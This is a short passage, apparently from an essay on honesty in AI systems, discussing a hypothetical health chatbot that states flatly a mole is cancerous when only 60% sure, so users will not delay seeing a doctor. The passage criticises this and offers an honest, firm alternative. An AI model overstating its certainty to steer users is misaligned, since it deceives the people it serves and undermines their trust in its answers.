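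Overstatement is hardest to judge when it would help the user. A health chatbot that is 60% sure a mole is cancerous might say flatly that it is, because people who hear "probably" sometimes put off seeing a doctor. Many philosophers would say that the benefit can justify the deception but that the deception is still objectionable, so an equally effective honest answer would be better. There often is one, because advice can be firm even when the facts are uncertain. The chatbot could say, "I can't be sure that this is cancer, but you need to see a doctor this week."
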